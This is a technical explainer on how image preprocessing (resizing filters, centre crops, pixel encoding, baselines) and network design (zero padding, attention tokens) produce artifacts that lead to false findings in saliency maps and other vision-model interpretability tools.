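# How preprocessing and architectural artifacts create false findings in vision model interpretability

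## From image file to heatmap, and how a finding can be false

Vision model interpretability is the study of how neural networks that process images arrive at their outputs. A typical image classifier contains tens of millions of learned numbers, none with an obvious meaning, so researchers look for visual summaries that a person can check. The most familiar is the saliency map, or attribution map, a heatmap that scores how much each pixel or region mattered to one output. Other pictures plot quantities from inside the network. People use these pictures to find bugs, to judge whether a classifier has learned what its makers intended, and to support general claims about what networks represent.

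These pictures come at the end of a chain of processing steps, and any step can leave a pattern. An artifact is a pattern in a map or in a network's internal features that comes from processing or architecture rather than from the content of the image. Artifacts do little harm while everyone recognises them. A false finding occurs when someone mistakes the effect of a processing or design choice for evidence of what the model uses or represents.

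### Preparing the image

Software must convert a 1920 by 1080 pixel JPEG photograph before a classifier that accepts only 224 by 224 pixel squares can use it. It first decodes the file into a grid of red, green and blue values, and different decoders produce slightly different values. *SysNoise* (2023), a benchmark of mismatches between training and deployment software, traces these small shifts to details such as how a decoder computes the cosine function. Their average effect on accuracy can be tiny. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) found that accuracy differed by less than 0.01% between three common decoders, but by 1 to 2% between two common resizing methods.

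Resizing comes next. Shocher (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling*, breaks the usual procedure into four steps. The software projects each output pixel back to a location in the input grid, gathers the input pixels around that location, weights them by their offset from it, and adds up the weighted values. For a scale factor *s*, output pixel *n* lands at input position

$$G[n] = \frac{n}{s} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{s} - 1\right).$$

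If the short side shrinks from 1080 to 256 pixels, *s* is about 0.237. With positions counted from zero, the first output pixel lands at 1.61 and the next at 5.83, both between original pixels. Most values that reach the network are therefore blends of original pixels, and the weighting rule determines each blend.

The remaining preprocessing steps depend on the model. ResNet-50 is a much-studied network from 2015, and PyTorch, a widely used software library, includes a trained version called *resnet50*. Its documentation lists the steps for the original weights: resize to 256, crop to the central 224 by 224 square, rescale the values to between 0 and 1, then subtract a fixed mean from each colour channel and divide by a fixed standard deviation. A black pixel then has a red value of about −2.1, and zero represents a middling shade.

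In the example, the resize gives 455 by 256 pixels, and the crop keeps about 43% of the area. The network therefore receives only a central square, 945 pixels wide in the original photograph. A person standing in the roughly 487 columns cut from each side cannot affect the output. A newer set of weights for the same network is meant to be used with a resize to 232, which keeps about 52%, so two researchers who both report results on "ResNet-50" may have fed it different parts of the same picture. PyTorch's developers state that there is "no standard way" to prepare images, and that the wrong method can lower accuracy or produce incorrect outputs.

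Instead of cropping, some pipelines squash the whole photograph into a square or letterbox it, which means shrinking it with its proportions intact and filling the remainder with image padding (pixels added around a picture to give it the shape the model needs). This choice can distort the measurement being studied. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested how well a model trained on hospital ultrasound scans measured images from a cheap handheld probe. With the same images and trained models, squashing gave a mean absolute difference of 49.45 mm and letterboxing gave 16.59 mm. Squashing compresses the head along one axis, so the fitted ellipse is too small, and the squashed version under-measured every case. Someone who ran only that version would have attributed an error roughly three times too large to the probe. The gap between devices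 was not entirely an artifact, since the best pipeline still left a 6.9-fold difference.

### What the network does with the pixels

A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small learned filters over the image. Each filter produces a grid of responses, called a feature map, with high values where the local pixels match the filter's pattern. The network sets negative responses to zero, an operation called ReLU, and the next layer applies new filters to the resulting maps. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) found that one such network responded to corners and colour edges in its second layer, textures in its third, and dog faces and whole objects in later layers. The feature maps also shrink from layer to layer. In the residual networks introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), which include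 ResNet-50, their sides measure 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 cells. Each cell of the final 7 by 7 map corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 input pixels, but its value depends on a wider area because each layer of filters combines neighbouring cells.

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), an image of height *H* and width *W* yields *N* = *HW*/*P*² patches of side *P*, so a 224 by 224 input with 16-pixel patches gives 196. Each of these patches is a list of 768 numbers (16 × 16 pixels in three colours). A learned linear projection turns that list into a vector, the patch token, and the model adds a learned code for the patch's position. The model also puts a [CLS] token at the start of the sequence, and the final value of this token summarises the whole image.

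The tokens then pass through a stack of layers, where they exchange information by attention. The model computes three short vectors for every token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the similarities into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to average the values. Several of these operations, called heads, run in parallel.

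A CNN assumes more about space than a ViT does, because every layer is built to combine information from neighbouring positions. A ViT uses the image's spatial layout only when it cuts the image into patches and when its position codes are adjusted for a new image size. It must learn all other spatial relations. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some attention heads in the lowest layers already drew on most of the image. After a few layers, a token that began as a patch of sky in the top corner can carry information from anywhere in the picture.

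| Stage of the example | Grid | Side of one unit, in pixels of the original photo |
|---|---|---|
| Original photo | 1920 × 1080 | 1 |
| After resizing | 455 × 256 | 4.2 |
| After cropping | 224 × 224 | 4.2 |
| ViT patches | 14 × 14 | 68 |
| Last ResNet-50 feature map | 7 × 7 | 135 |

### Four ways to make a map

Gradient maps are among the earliest methods for explaining deep classifiers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the score *S* that a network gives to a class and calculated how fast it changes as each pixel of the image *I* changes. The value at row *i* and column *j* is the largest such rate among the colour channels *c*:

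$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial S}{\partial I_{ijc}} \right|$$

One backward pass through the network produces the whole map. The gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in each pixel, not how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score were a simple weighted sum of pixels, the gradient would be the list of weights, and the map would be identical for every photograph. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) therefore goes further than the formula supports when it describes a high-scoring pixel as one the network is "looking at".

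Grad-CAM works on a late feature map instead of on pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, give each channel *k* of the chosen layer (the output *A* of one filter) a single weight, which is the average gradient of the class score *y* over all *Z* cells of that channel. They then add up the weighted channels and keep the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

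The map has only the resolution of the layer it comes from, which is 7 by 7 for the last feature map of ResNet-50. It is also specific to a class. In a picture with a cat and a dog, the map for "cat" highlights the cat, while raw pixel gradients look much the same for either class.

An attention map requires no gradient. It displays the weights with which the [CLS] token draws on each patch token, usually in the last layer and averaged over the heads. For one head, the weight on token *j* is

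$$a_j = \frac{\exp(q_{\mathrm{CLS}}\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_{\mathrm{CLS}}\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

where *q* and *k* are the query and key vectors and *d* is their length. Leaving out the weight that [CLS] places on itself, 196 numbers remain, which form a 14 by 14 grid. No class appears in the formula, so the map is the same whichever label one asks about. And because the weights must add up to one, they have to fall somewhere even when no patch is informative.

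Occlusion uses only the network's inputs and outputs. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across the image and recorded the classifier's output at each position. The map shows the drop in score, *S*(*I*) − *S*(*I*ᵣ), where *I*ᵣ is the image with the square at position *r*. In one of their pictures, the top label was "pomeranian" for most positions, but covering the dog's face changed it to "tennis ball", the other object in the scene. Occlusion is the closest of the four methods to an experiment, and the slowest. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) note in *Saliency Strikes Back* that methods which alter the input can need thousands of runs of the network for one explanation. In their comparison, such methods also scored higher on faithfulness, which measures how strongly the prediction responds when pixels are inserted or deleted in the order the map ranks them. One weakness of occlusion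 is that the network may react to the grey square itself, as well as to the loss of what it covers.

### Enlargement and overlay

Software usually enlarges a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 before a reader sees it. This is commonly done by bilinear interpolation, which turns 49 values into 50,176 and the blocks into smooth blobs. The software usually also stretches the values to fill the colour scale, so the strongest cell appears red even if its score is negligible. It then lays the colours over the image.

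That last step can go wrong if a program stretches the map over the full photograph, because the map covers only the crop. In the running example, the leftmost cells of a ResNet-50 map centre on column 555 of the original file. Stretching the map puts them near column 137, more than 400 pixels away and possibly on a different object.

### Three kinds of false finding

The first kind is a map that highlights something the model does not use. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a CNN with a known blind spot to demonstrate this. They cut the connections between the lower 9 of the 14 rows of its last feature map and the classification layers. The remaining cells still received input from pixels well below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 rows, or 24% of its area, had no influence on the classification. The network still reached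 66.5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of 1,000 categories, against 71.5% without the cut. The researchers then made 100 composite pictures with one animal in the upper part and another of the same kind in the blind strip.

A correct map would leave the strip blank. On a scale from 0 (blank) to 100 (all highlighting inside the strip), Grad-CAM averaged 22.7. EigenCAM, a related method, averaged 51.7, close to the 49 that a map spread evenly over the whole image would score. Grad-CAM highlights the strip because its formula gives each channel one weight for its entire area, so cells that the later layers ignore light up along with cells that they use. HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradient and feature map cell by cell, scored 0. But it blanked the lower 61% of the image, including rows that could affect the output.

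In other cases the heatmap is right but the conclusion drawn from it is wrong. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a classifier, built on an older technique than deep learning, that recognised horses in a public photo collection with high accuracy. The heatmaps, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that divides the output score among the pixels, centred on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from car to horse. The model did use the tag, so it was wrong to infer from its good test score that it had learned what horses look like. The same team found a neural network using image padding as a cue for aeroplanes, so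 misleading cues can come from preprocessing as well as from the photographer.

Newer models have the same weakness. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) reports that a truck classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images paired with captions, relied partly on a logo in the lower left corner. Some cues are not visible. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025), Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues tested 47 networks that turn images into vectors, and trained simple classifiers to predict from the vectors how each picture had been processed. With CLIP-type models, accuracy could exceed 80% for the level of JPEG compression, where chance is 17%, and for the amount of sharpening or resizing, where chance is 33%. These traces could also improve or worsen predictions of a picture's category, depending on whether the processing pointed towards the true category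 or away from it. A heatmap is poorly suited to exposing this because compression affects the whole picture, and a map that highlights only the object does not rule it out.

Finally, a model's internal computation can produce patterns that look like evidence from the image. An attention map of a photograph may have a few very bright cells on empty background, such as sky, which makes the background seem to have determined the label. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) re-examines such cells in several families of vision transformer. Some coincide with high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens with far longer vectors than the others. Earlier work had explained these as spare patches that the model reuses for internal computation. Unlike the highlights Grad-CAM placed in the blind strip, the attention weights are genuine, and the [CLS] token does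 draw on those positions. But a token may no longer describe the image patch it started from.

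## Resizing, cropping and pixel scaling before the model

Before an image reaches a network's first layer, software resizes it by blending or skipping pixels, crops it, and converts its pixel values to a range with set numbers for black and white. These choices affect every later map, but the finished heatmap doesn't show what they were.

### Pixel scaling

Pixel encoding is a matter of convention, so one program may encode a greyscale image from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and another from −1 (black) to 0 (white). In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) compared two networks that behave identically and differ only in their input encoding, and showed that this difference alone can change an explanation.

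Suppose a first-layer neuron in network 1 multiplies the pixels *x* by weights *w* and adds a bias *b*. Network 2 has the same weights, but every image arrives with a constant *m* added to it. This *m* can be one number for the whole image or a fixed picture with its own value at each pixel. If the bias becomes *b* − *w*·*m*, the shift cancels:

$$w\cdot(x+m) + (b - w\cdot m) = w\cdot x + b$$

All later layers then receive the same numbers, so the two networks give the same output for every image. Their gradients also agree, because network 2 is the function *f*₂(*u*) = *f*₁(*u* − *m*), and shifting a function's input by a constant does not change its slope at the corresponding point.

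Some saliency methods nevertheless produce different maps for the two networks. Gradient-times-input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, which brings the shift back in:

$$\nabla f_2(x+m)\odot(x+m) = \nabla f_1(x)\odot x + \nabla f_1(x)\odot m$$

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The last term exists only because of the encoding.

Integrated gradients, a more elaborate method, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image *x*₀ (the reference input against which the method measures each pixel's contribution) to the actual image. It then multiplies by the difference between the two:

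$$\mathrm{IG}(x) = (x-x_0)\odot\int_0^1 \nabla f\big(x_0+\alpha(x-x_0)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Many users set the baseline to zero. This compares the picture with a zero image, which is black in network 1 but white in network 2, where *m* = −1.

Kindermans and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Network 1 had three layers of 1,024 neurons and took pixel values from 0 to 1. Network 2 took the same digits with values from −1 to 0, and both reached 98.3% accuracy. Raw gradients gave identical maps for the two networks. So did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which modify the backward pass to isolate the input pattern that excites a neuron. The maps differed between the networks for gradient-times-input, integrated gradients with a zero baseline, and layer-wise relevance propagation (the method behind the horse heatmaps). SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of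 many noisy copies of an image, gave identical maps only when the method it averaged did.

Two networks that give the same output for every image can get very different gradient-times-input attributions if their pixels are encoded differently. MNIST digits are light strokes on a dark background. In the first encoding the background is 0, so gradient-times-input must score it as zero. In the second the background is −1 and the brightest strokes are 0, so those strokes must score zero. An analyst could conclude that the first network relies on the digit and the second on the empty space around it.

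### Choosing a baseline image

A defender of integrated gradients can reply that zero was the wrong baseline for network 2. If the baseline is meant to be black, it should use the value that represents black in each network's encoding. Kindermans and colleagues tried this by filling the baseline with the lowest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 for network 1 and −1 for network 2. The difference between image and baseline was then the same in both networks, and the maps were also the same.

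This repair fails when the shift varies from pixel to pixel. The researchers used a checkerboard as *m* and again adjusted the biases to keep the predictions the same. Subtracting the lowest value in the dataset, which is a single number, left the checkerboard in place, and the pattern appeared in the maps.

They then planted a picture of their choice. To make gradient-times-input display a target map *ŝ* for a particular image, one solves for the shift:

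$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f_1(x)} - x$$

The researchers used a hand-drawn cat as the target and limited the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible. Gradient-times-input, layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients with either baseline then included a cat in their explanations of how the model recognised a digit.

| Method | Same shift at every pixel | Patterned shift |
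|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |
| Gradient-times-input | Map changes | Map changes |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Map unchanged | Map changes |
| PatternAttribution | Map unchanged | Map unchanged |

PatternAttribution, which several of the same researchers had developed, takes its reference point from how pixel values vary together across the dataset. Adding a constant does not affect that variation, so the method passes the test. But passing is only a minimum requirement, because a method that produced the same map for every image would also pass.

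A more complete repair is to shift the baseline by the same amount as the image. Then (*x* + *m*) − (*x*₀ + *m*) = *x* − *x*₀, and the maps agree for any constant *m*. But this requires knowing the shift. Kindermans and colleagues similarly point out that normalising the data would fix many methods if it undid the exact shift, but that it offers no guarantee against other transformations.

A correctly shifted baseline still affects what the map can show. The factor *x* − *x*₀ is zero for every pixel that matches the baseline, so a black baseline leaves a panda's black patches blank however much the classifier relies on them. PyTorch's preprocessing for ResNet-50 maps a middling shade to zero, so a zero baseline blanks the mid-toned pixels instead. These blank areas don't mean that the network ignored those pixels, but readers may think so if the caption leaves out the baseline.

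Subtracting the mean during normalisation doesn't change raw gradients, but the division that follows does. Dividing a colour channel by a constant multiplies the gradient with respect to the new values by that constant. The usual constants for ImageNet models are 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so this changes the relative weight of the three channels by only about 2%. In gradient-times-input, the division cancels out, but subtracting the mean still affects the result.

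The cat had to be constructed deliberately, and the experiment used a small network on simple images. Ordinary pipelines subtract one number per colour channel and do not add hidden pictures. In everyday work, analysts are more likely to misunderstand what their baseline represents.

### Resizing

Aliasing creates false patterns when software samples a signal too coarsely without smoothing it first. For example, a row of fine stripes might have the pixel values 0, 0, 90, repeated many times. Keeping every fourth pixel gives 0, 0, 90, 0, 0, 90. Each cycle now spans 12 original pixels instead of 3, so the network receives broad stripes that were never in the scene. Averaging each block of four pixels instead gives 22.5, 22.5, 45, repeated. The false stripes remain, but their contrast falls from 90 to 22.5. A wider and smoother filter would bring all the values closer to the true average of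 30.

Small differences between programs can change which pixels remain when an image is shrunk. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* includes a specially made 6 by 6 image that turns entirely black when Pillow shrinks it by nearest-neighbour sampling, and entirely white when OpenCV does. The differences are less extreme in photographs.

The main safeguard is to widen the filter to match the reduction, so that it draws on every pixel in the photograph. A bilinear filter of fixed width blends only the two nearest pixels along each axis. In the running example, the first two output pixels fall at positions 1.61 and 5.83, so the filter uses pixels 1 and 2 for the first output and pixels 5 and 6 for the second, and it skips 3 and 4. Over the whole photograph it uses about 22% of the pixels, and changing any of the others would have no effect on the network.

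Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021), in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, found that Pillow widened its filters, while OpenCV, TensorFlow and PyTorch did not by default at the time. They measured the effects with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which summarises the features of two sets of images in the Inception V3 network and calculates the distance between the summaries. Identical sets score 0.

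The researchers shrank the same face photographs from 1024 to 299 pixels in different ways and scored how much each version differed from Pillow's bicubic output. Pillow's bilinear filter, which also widens when shrinking an image, scored 0.64. The TensorFlow and PyTorch bilinear filters scored 4.34 and 4.36, and nearest-neighbour sampling scored 7.43. Faces generated by StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against real ones when Pillow's bicubic filter resized both sets. By this measure, changing the library made a larger difference than replacing the photographs with generated faces. The network's feature maps also changed visibly.

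Resizing defaults and options have since multiplied. In an audit of current libraries, Shocher reports that Pillow, JAX and PyTorch widen their filters when antialiasing is on, while scikit-image blurs the picture first and OpenCV's cubic and Lanczos filters keep a fixed width. Shocher also shrank 50 scenes from 2047 to 255 pixels, once directly and once in five steps within the same library. Between the two versions, the top prediction of two small classifiers changed in 2% to 44% of cases, depending on the library, the filter and the classifier. Random noise of the same size often changed at least as many predictions, so the classifiers were sensitive to small pixel changes in general, of which resizing is one ordinary source.

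Few studies have directly tested how the resizing filter changes a saliency map. Parmar and colleagues measured its effect on features, and Shocher measured its effect on predictions. Because Grad-CAM is a weighted sum of feature maps, the altered features give good reason to expect altered heatmaps, but how much they change, and where, is unknown from these results. If the filter changes the top prediction, a program that explains the top-ranked class will explain a different label. Results are also hard to replicate if nobody records the filter. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) noted that model developers seldom described their resizing method, and showed that swapping nearest-neighbour for bilinear sampling changed the top five predictions of an Inception model.

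Resizing has produced at least one probable false finding about what networks learn from photographs. Liu and He trained a classifier to tell which of three large web collections an image came from. It reached 84.7% accuracy, where chance is 33%, and they took this as a sign that the collections differ in content. But 20 human experts averaged 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, trace much of the effect to image size. The collections contain photographs of different native resolutions, so shrinking them all to one size leaves different interpolation traces. Models could still tell the collections apart when procedurally generated images with no meaningful content replaced the photographs.

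Saleknia and Sabokrou then grouped the real photographs with DINOv2, a vision transformer whose training makes its features less sensitive to changes of scale. The groups matched the collections at close to chance level. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because clustering picks out the largest differences among images, such as animals versus buildings, and can miss a real but modest difference between collections. The experiments show that the classifier's accuracy is a poor measure of difference in content, but the collections may still differ in content.

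Resizing can also remove detail that a person sees in the original file, so the file doesn't reliably show what detail a model can use. In *Effect of Input Resolution on Retinal Vessel Segmentation Performance*, Amarnath (2026) trained the same type of network to trace blood vessels in eye photographs at several sizes. In a dataset of small images, reducing the width from 565 to 141 pixels cut the share of thin-vessel pixels the network found from 67% to 51%. In a dataset of much larger images, reducing the width from 3504 to 876 pixels raised that share from 58% to 65%, perhaps because the network handled vessels better at that scale.

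In the extreme case, resizing removes all the evidence a model needs to answer correctly. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They constructed pairs of images that call for opposite answers at full resolution but become bit-for-bit identical after the model's own resizing. Their method could produce such pairs for 17 of the 20 preprocessing configurations they examined. They ran 18 pairs through models, and both images in each pair received exactly the same score.

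These pairs are artificial, and Cakiroglu and colleagues do not claim that ordinary errors arise this way. But the pairs do reveal a problem with how people judge explanations, because human labellers see the full picture while the model receives the resized one. Any saliency map computed from the resized input must be the same for both members of a pair. If an analyst lays that map over the original image, it may highlight the region a person would use to decide the answer, even though the deciding detail never reached the model.

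### Cropping

A centre crop discards everything outside the central region, which in the running example is more than half of the photograph. An analyst who opens the original file may see an informative object near the edge, notice that the heatmap does not highlight it, and conclude that the network ignores such objects, even though the crop removed this one before the image reached the network.

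An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a prediction to a mark that the network did not receive. Many ImageNet photographs in the class "carton" have Chinese-character watermarks across the middle, and often a timestamp or web domain in the bottom right corner. Either could serve as a shortcut to the label. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) found that VGG16, an older CNN, took part of its evidence for "carton" from the central watermarks. To confirm this, they pasted watermarks onto a quarter of the images from four similar classes, such as "crate" and "envelope". Accuracy on the five-class task fell from about 82% to 76%.

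Chormai and colleagues consider it unlikely that models rely on the timestamps, because the usual centre crop cuts off the corner where they appear. They inferred this from the preprocessing rather than testing it. A timestamp outside the crop cannot have affected a given prediction. However, training commonly uses random crops, some of which include the corner, so a network could have learned the cue and still react to a timestamp that falls inside the crop.

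Cropping does not protect against marks near the centre. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) found that the watermarks also influence other ImageNet classes, including "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe". Whether a stray mark can mislead a classifier therefore depends partly on where it sits relative to the crop.

The crop can also distort the scores used to rank saliency methods. One common test draws a box around the highlighted region and compares it with a human-drawn box around the object. The method succeeds if the area the two boxes share is more than half of the area they cover together. *Classifier-agnostic saliency map extraction* (2018) points out that success may be impossible when the crop hides more than half of the object. If only 40% of the human-drawn box lies inside the crop, even a perfect map of the visible part cannot score above 0.4. Squashing the whole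 picture into a square avoids the problem but changes the object's proportions. For the method in that paper, the choice shifted the localisation score by only 0.6%, so it can decide the result for particular images and still have little effect on the average.

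## Padding around the image and inside convolutional layers

Image padding, such as letterboxing, happens once, before the network runs. Layer padding adds values, usually zeros, around the feature maps inside a CNN, and most convolutional layers repeat it. Both can leave strips along the edges of a map. Layer padding is harder to notice because it doesn't appear in the input image.

### Zeros at the edge of a feature map

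A 3 by 3 filter needs a neighbour on every side of its central cell, so without padding it cannot be centred on the outermost cells. Each layer would then trim two rows and two columns from the map, and a deep network would soon run out of cells. Padding also makes the filter's coverage of the map more even. A cell well inside the map contributes to nine output values, while a corner cell contributes to one without padding and four with a single ring of zeros.

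These zeros can create a pattern that isn't in the image. Suppose every value in the input image is zero, and the first layer adds a constant that brings each cell of its feature map to 1. The second layer averages each 3 by 3 neighbourhood. An interior cell averages nine ones and stays at 1. A cell on the top edge averages six ones and three zeros, which gives 0.67, and a corner cell gets 0.44. After a third layer of the same kind, the edge drops to 0.56 and the row beneath it to 0.89, so the border effect is now two cells thick.

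Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Pad*, traced this effect through a publicly available traffic-light detector. The detector gave a small but visible light a high score in one frame of a driving video but missed it in the next, where the main difference was a slight vertical shift. To find out why, the researchers ran the detector on a blank image, so that only patterns produced by the network remained, and averaged the feature maps at each layer.

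The first layer's average map was uniform. The second had a border one cell wide, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides. Real filters have both positive and negative weights, so multiplying some of them by the padding zeros can raise or lower the output. The border grew thicker and more uneven in later layers, and by the eighth, lines had begun to spread inwards from it. The same lines appeared in the average maps of real road scenes, where they matched nothing on the road.

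The detector uses 512 of these feature maps to score each location in a 45 by 80 grid as traffic light or background. On the blank image, a band near the top had higher background scores and lower traffic-light scores than the rest. In a real scene, a clearly visible traffic light inside this band scored 7%, far below the detection threshold. Shifting the scene up or down brought back a high score.

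The researchers then ran the detector on images that each contained one traffic light at a different location. It failed exactly when the light was within the band. Because only the position changed, this is strong evidence that the network causes the blind spot, rather than anything unusual about the missed light. An analyst who had only the failed frame could easily blame the light's size or colour.

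### Why 224 pixels leads to uneven padding

The border effect differs from side to side partly because downsampling layers in many networks use their padding on only two sides. These layers move the filter two cells at a time, which halves the size of the map.

Let *h* be the height of the incoming map and *h*′ the height of the outgoing one. The layer adds *p* rows of padding at the top and *p* at the bottom, so the padded map has *h* + 2*p* rows. A filter of height *k* takes *h*′ positions, each *s* rows below the last, and therefore covers *s*(*h*′ − 1) + *k* rows in total. The layer uses all its padding when the two numbers match:

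$$h + 2p = s(h'-1) + k$$

The common setting is *k* = 3, *s* = 2 and *p* = 1, which gives

$$h = 2h' - 1$$

An input of 225 rows meets this condition, since 2 × 113 − 1 = 225. An input of 224 does not. Padding brings it to 226 rows, but the filter's 112 positions cover only 225 of them. The bottom row of zeros goes unused, as does the right-hand column, so zeros enter the calculation only at the top and left. The same thing happens at every later downsampling layer:

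| Downsampling layer | Sizes from a 225-pixel input | Sizes from a 224-pixel input | Incoming size needed for the 224-pixel network's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 225 → 113 | 224 → 112 | 223 |
| 2 | 113 → 57 | 112 → 56 | 111 |
| 3 | 57 → 29 | 56 → 28 | 55 |
| 4 | 29 → 15 | 28 → 14 | 27 |
| 5 | 15 → 8 | 14 → 7 | 13 |

A network with five such layers needs an input size one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. ResNets follow this rule even though their first layer has a 7 by 7 filter, because that layer has three rows of padding on each side, so *k* − 2*p* is still 1. VGG networks downsample with 2 by 2 windows and no padding, so they need a multiple of 32 instead, such as 224.

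Uneven padding also affects what a network learns. During training at 224 pixels, filters overlap the padding zeros more often on their top and left sides than on their bottom and right sides. Alsallakh and colleagues averaged the filters in each layer of three ResNets and found that the average was clearly lopsided in a few layers next to downsampling layers. Training at 225 pixels removed most of the asymmetry. The researchers enlarged the images by adding one row and one column of a constant value on randomly chosen sides, which added no information.

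Accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly in all five networks they retrained:

| Network | Accuracy at 224 (%) | Accuracy at 225 (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.19 | 68.80 | 0.61 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.93 | 70.27 | 0.34 |
| ResNet-34 | 73.30 | 73.72 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.65 | 76.01 | 0.36 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 77.67 | 0.30 |

Evenly applied padding may not fully explain these gains, because a 225-pixel input also enlarges the final feature map from 7 by 7 to 8 by 8. The change in the filters is more direct evidence of padding's effect. Most of the tilt towards one corner in a standard ResNet's filters comes from the input size, but someone who plots those filters might look for the cause in the training photographs.

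Another remedy is mirror padding, which fills the border with a reflection of the neighbouring values. When the researchers switched the traffic-light detector to mirror padding, it could detect lights in its former blind spot, and its scores became nearly constant across the image. They also retrained it with mirror padding and measured average precision, a summary score that counts a detection as correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least a set amount. The score rose from 49.6% to 57% with a required overlap of 50%, and from 3.7% to 8.4% with a required overlap of 75%.

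Zero padding remains popular partly because it can make training and inference up to 50% faster. The alternatives have their own side effects. For example, circular padding joins opposite edges of the map, which creates a false seam unless the image is a panorama.

Padding also affects how much each pixel can contribute to the output. Alsallakh and colleagues set every weight in a network to 1 and counted the routes from each input pixel to the last convolutional layer. With zero padding, pixels near the border had fewer routes than pixels in the middle. A 256-pixel input made the padding uneven, which left pixels at the bottom and right with even fewer routes. In ResNets, the downsampling layers also produced a checkerboard pattern in the counts. An average heatmap that fades towards the edges may therefore partly reflect the architecture, as well as photographers' habit of centring their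 subject. That habit also makes ImageNet classifiers less vulnerable to border effects than detectors of small objects.

### Position information, and filters that seem to respond to sky or road

A convolutional filter uses the same weights everywhere, so in principle it responds to a pattern the same way wherever the pattern appears. Zero padding breaks this rule, and *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* explains how for CNNs that generate images. If a pixel's neighbourhood contains padding zeros, their number and arrangement indicate where the pixel lies relative to the boundary. In the theory's equations, a corner patch of the generated image therefore draws only on corner patches from the training images, and an edge patch only on edge patches.

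In this 2024 theory, the result is an intermediate case between a network with no information about location and one with the exact location of every pixel.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured the position information in trained classifiers. They froze each network and trained a one-layer readout to turn its feature maps into a fixed pattern, such as a ramp that brightens from left to right. The target was the same for every image, so the image's content could not help, and the readout could succeed only if the features carried information about position.

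On photographs, the readout's output had a correlation of 0.74 with the ramp when it used VGG16 and 0.93 when it used ResNet-152. The correlation was only 0.01 for a readout that received the raw pixels. With ResNet-152, the correlation was even higher for images with no content, at 0.99 for plain black or white images and 0.97 for random noise. Deeper layers held more position information. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 with the first block of layers to 0.66 with the fifth. The fifth block has eight times as many feature maps as the first, which makes the readout's task easier, but its correlation was also higher than that of the fourth block (0.61), which has the same number of maps.

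To find the source, Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, and the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. This test is imperfect because the network was trained with padding, so removing it could disrupt the features in other ways. But they also added zero padding to the readout that worked from raw pixels, and its correlation rose from 0.01 to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and 0.40 with two. Together, these results are good evidence that zero padding is a major source of position information.

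Alsallakh and colleagues suggest that uneven padding may explain part of this effect, since the studies used input sizes that cause it. This could be true for ResNet-152 but not for VGG16, because by their rule a 224-pixel input doesn't cause uneven padding in VGG16.

A follow-up paper, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), found that zero padding supplies more position information than reflected, repeated or circular padding. It also found that border effects change performance throughout the image, including at the centre. Position information can help when layout matters, as in labelling every pixel of a street scene, but it can hurt in tasks such as recognising textures, where layout doesn't matter.

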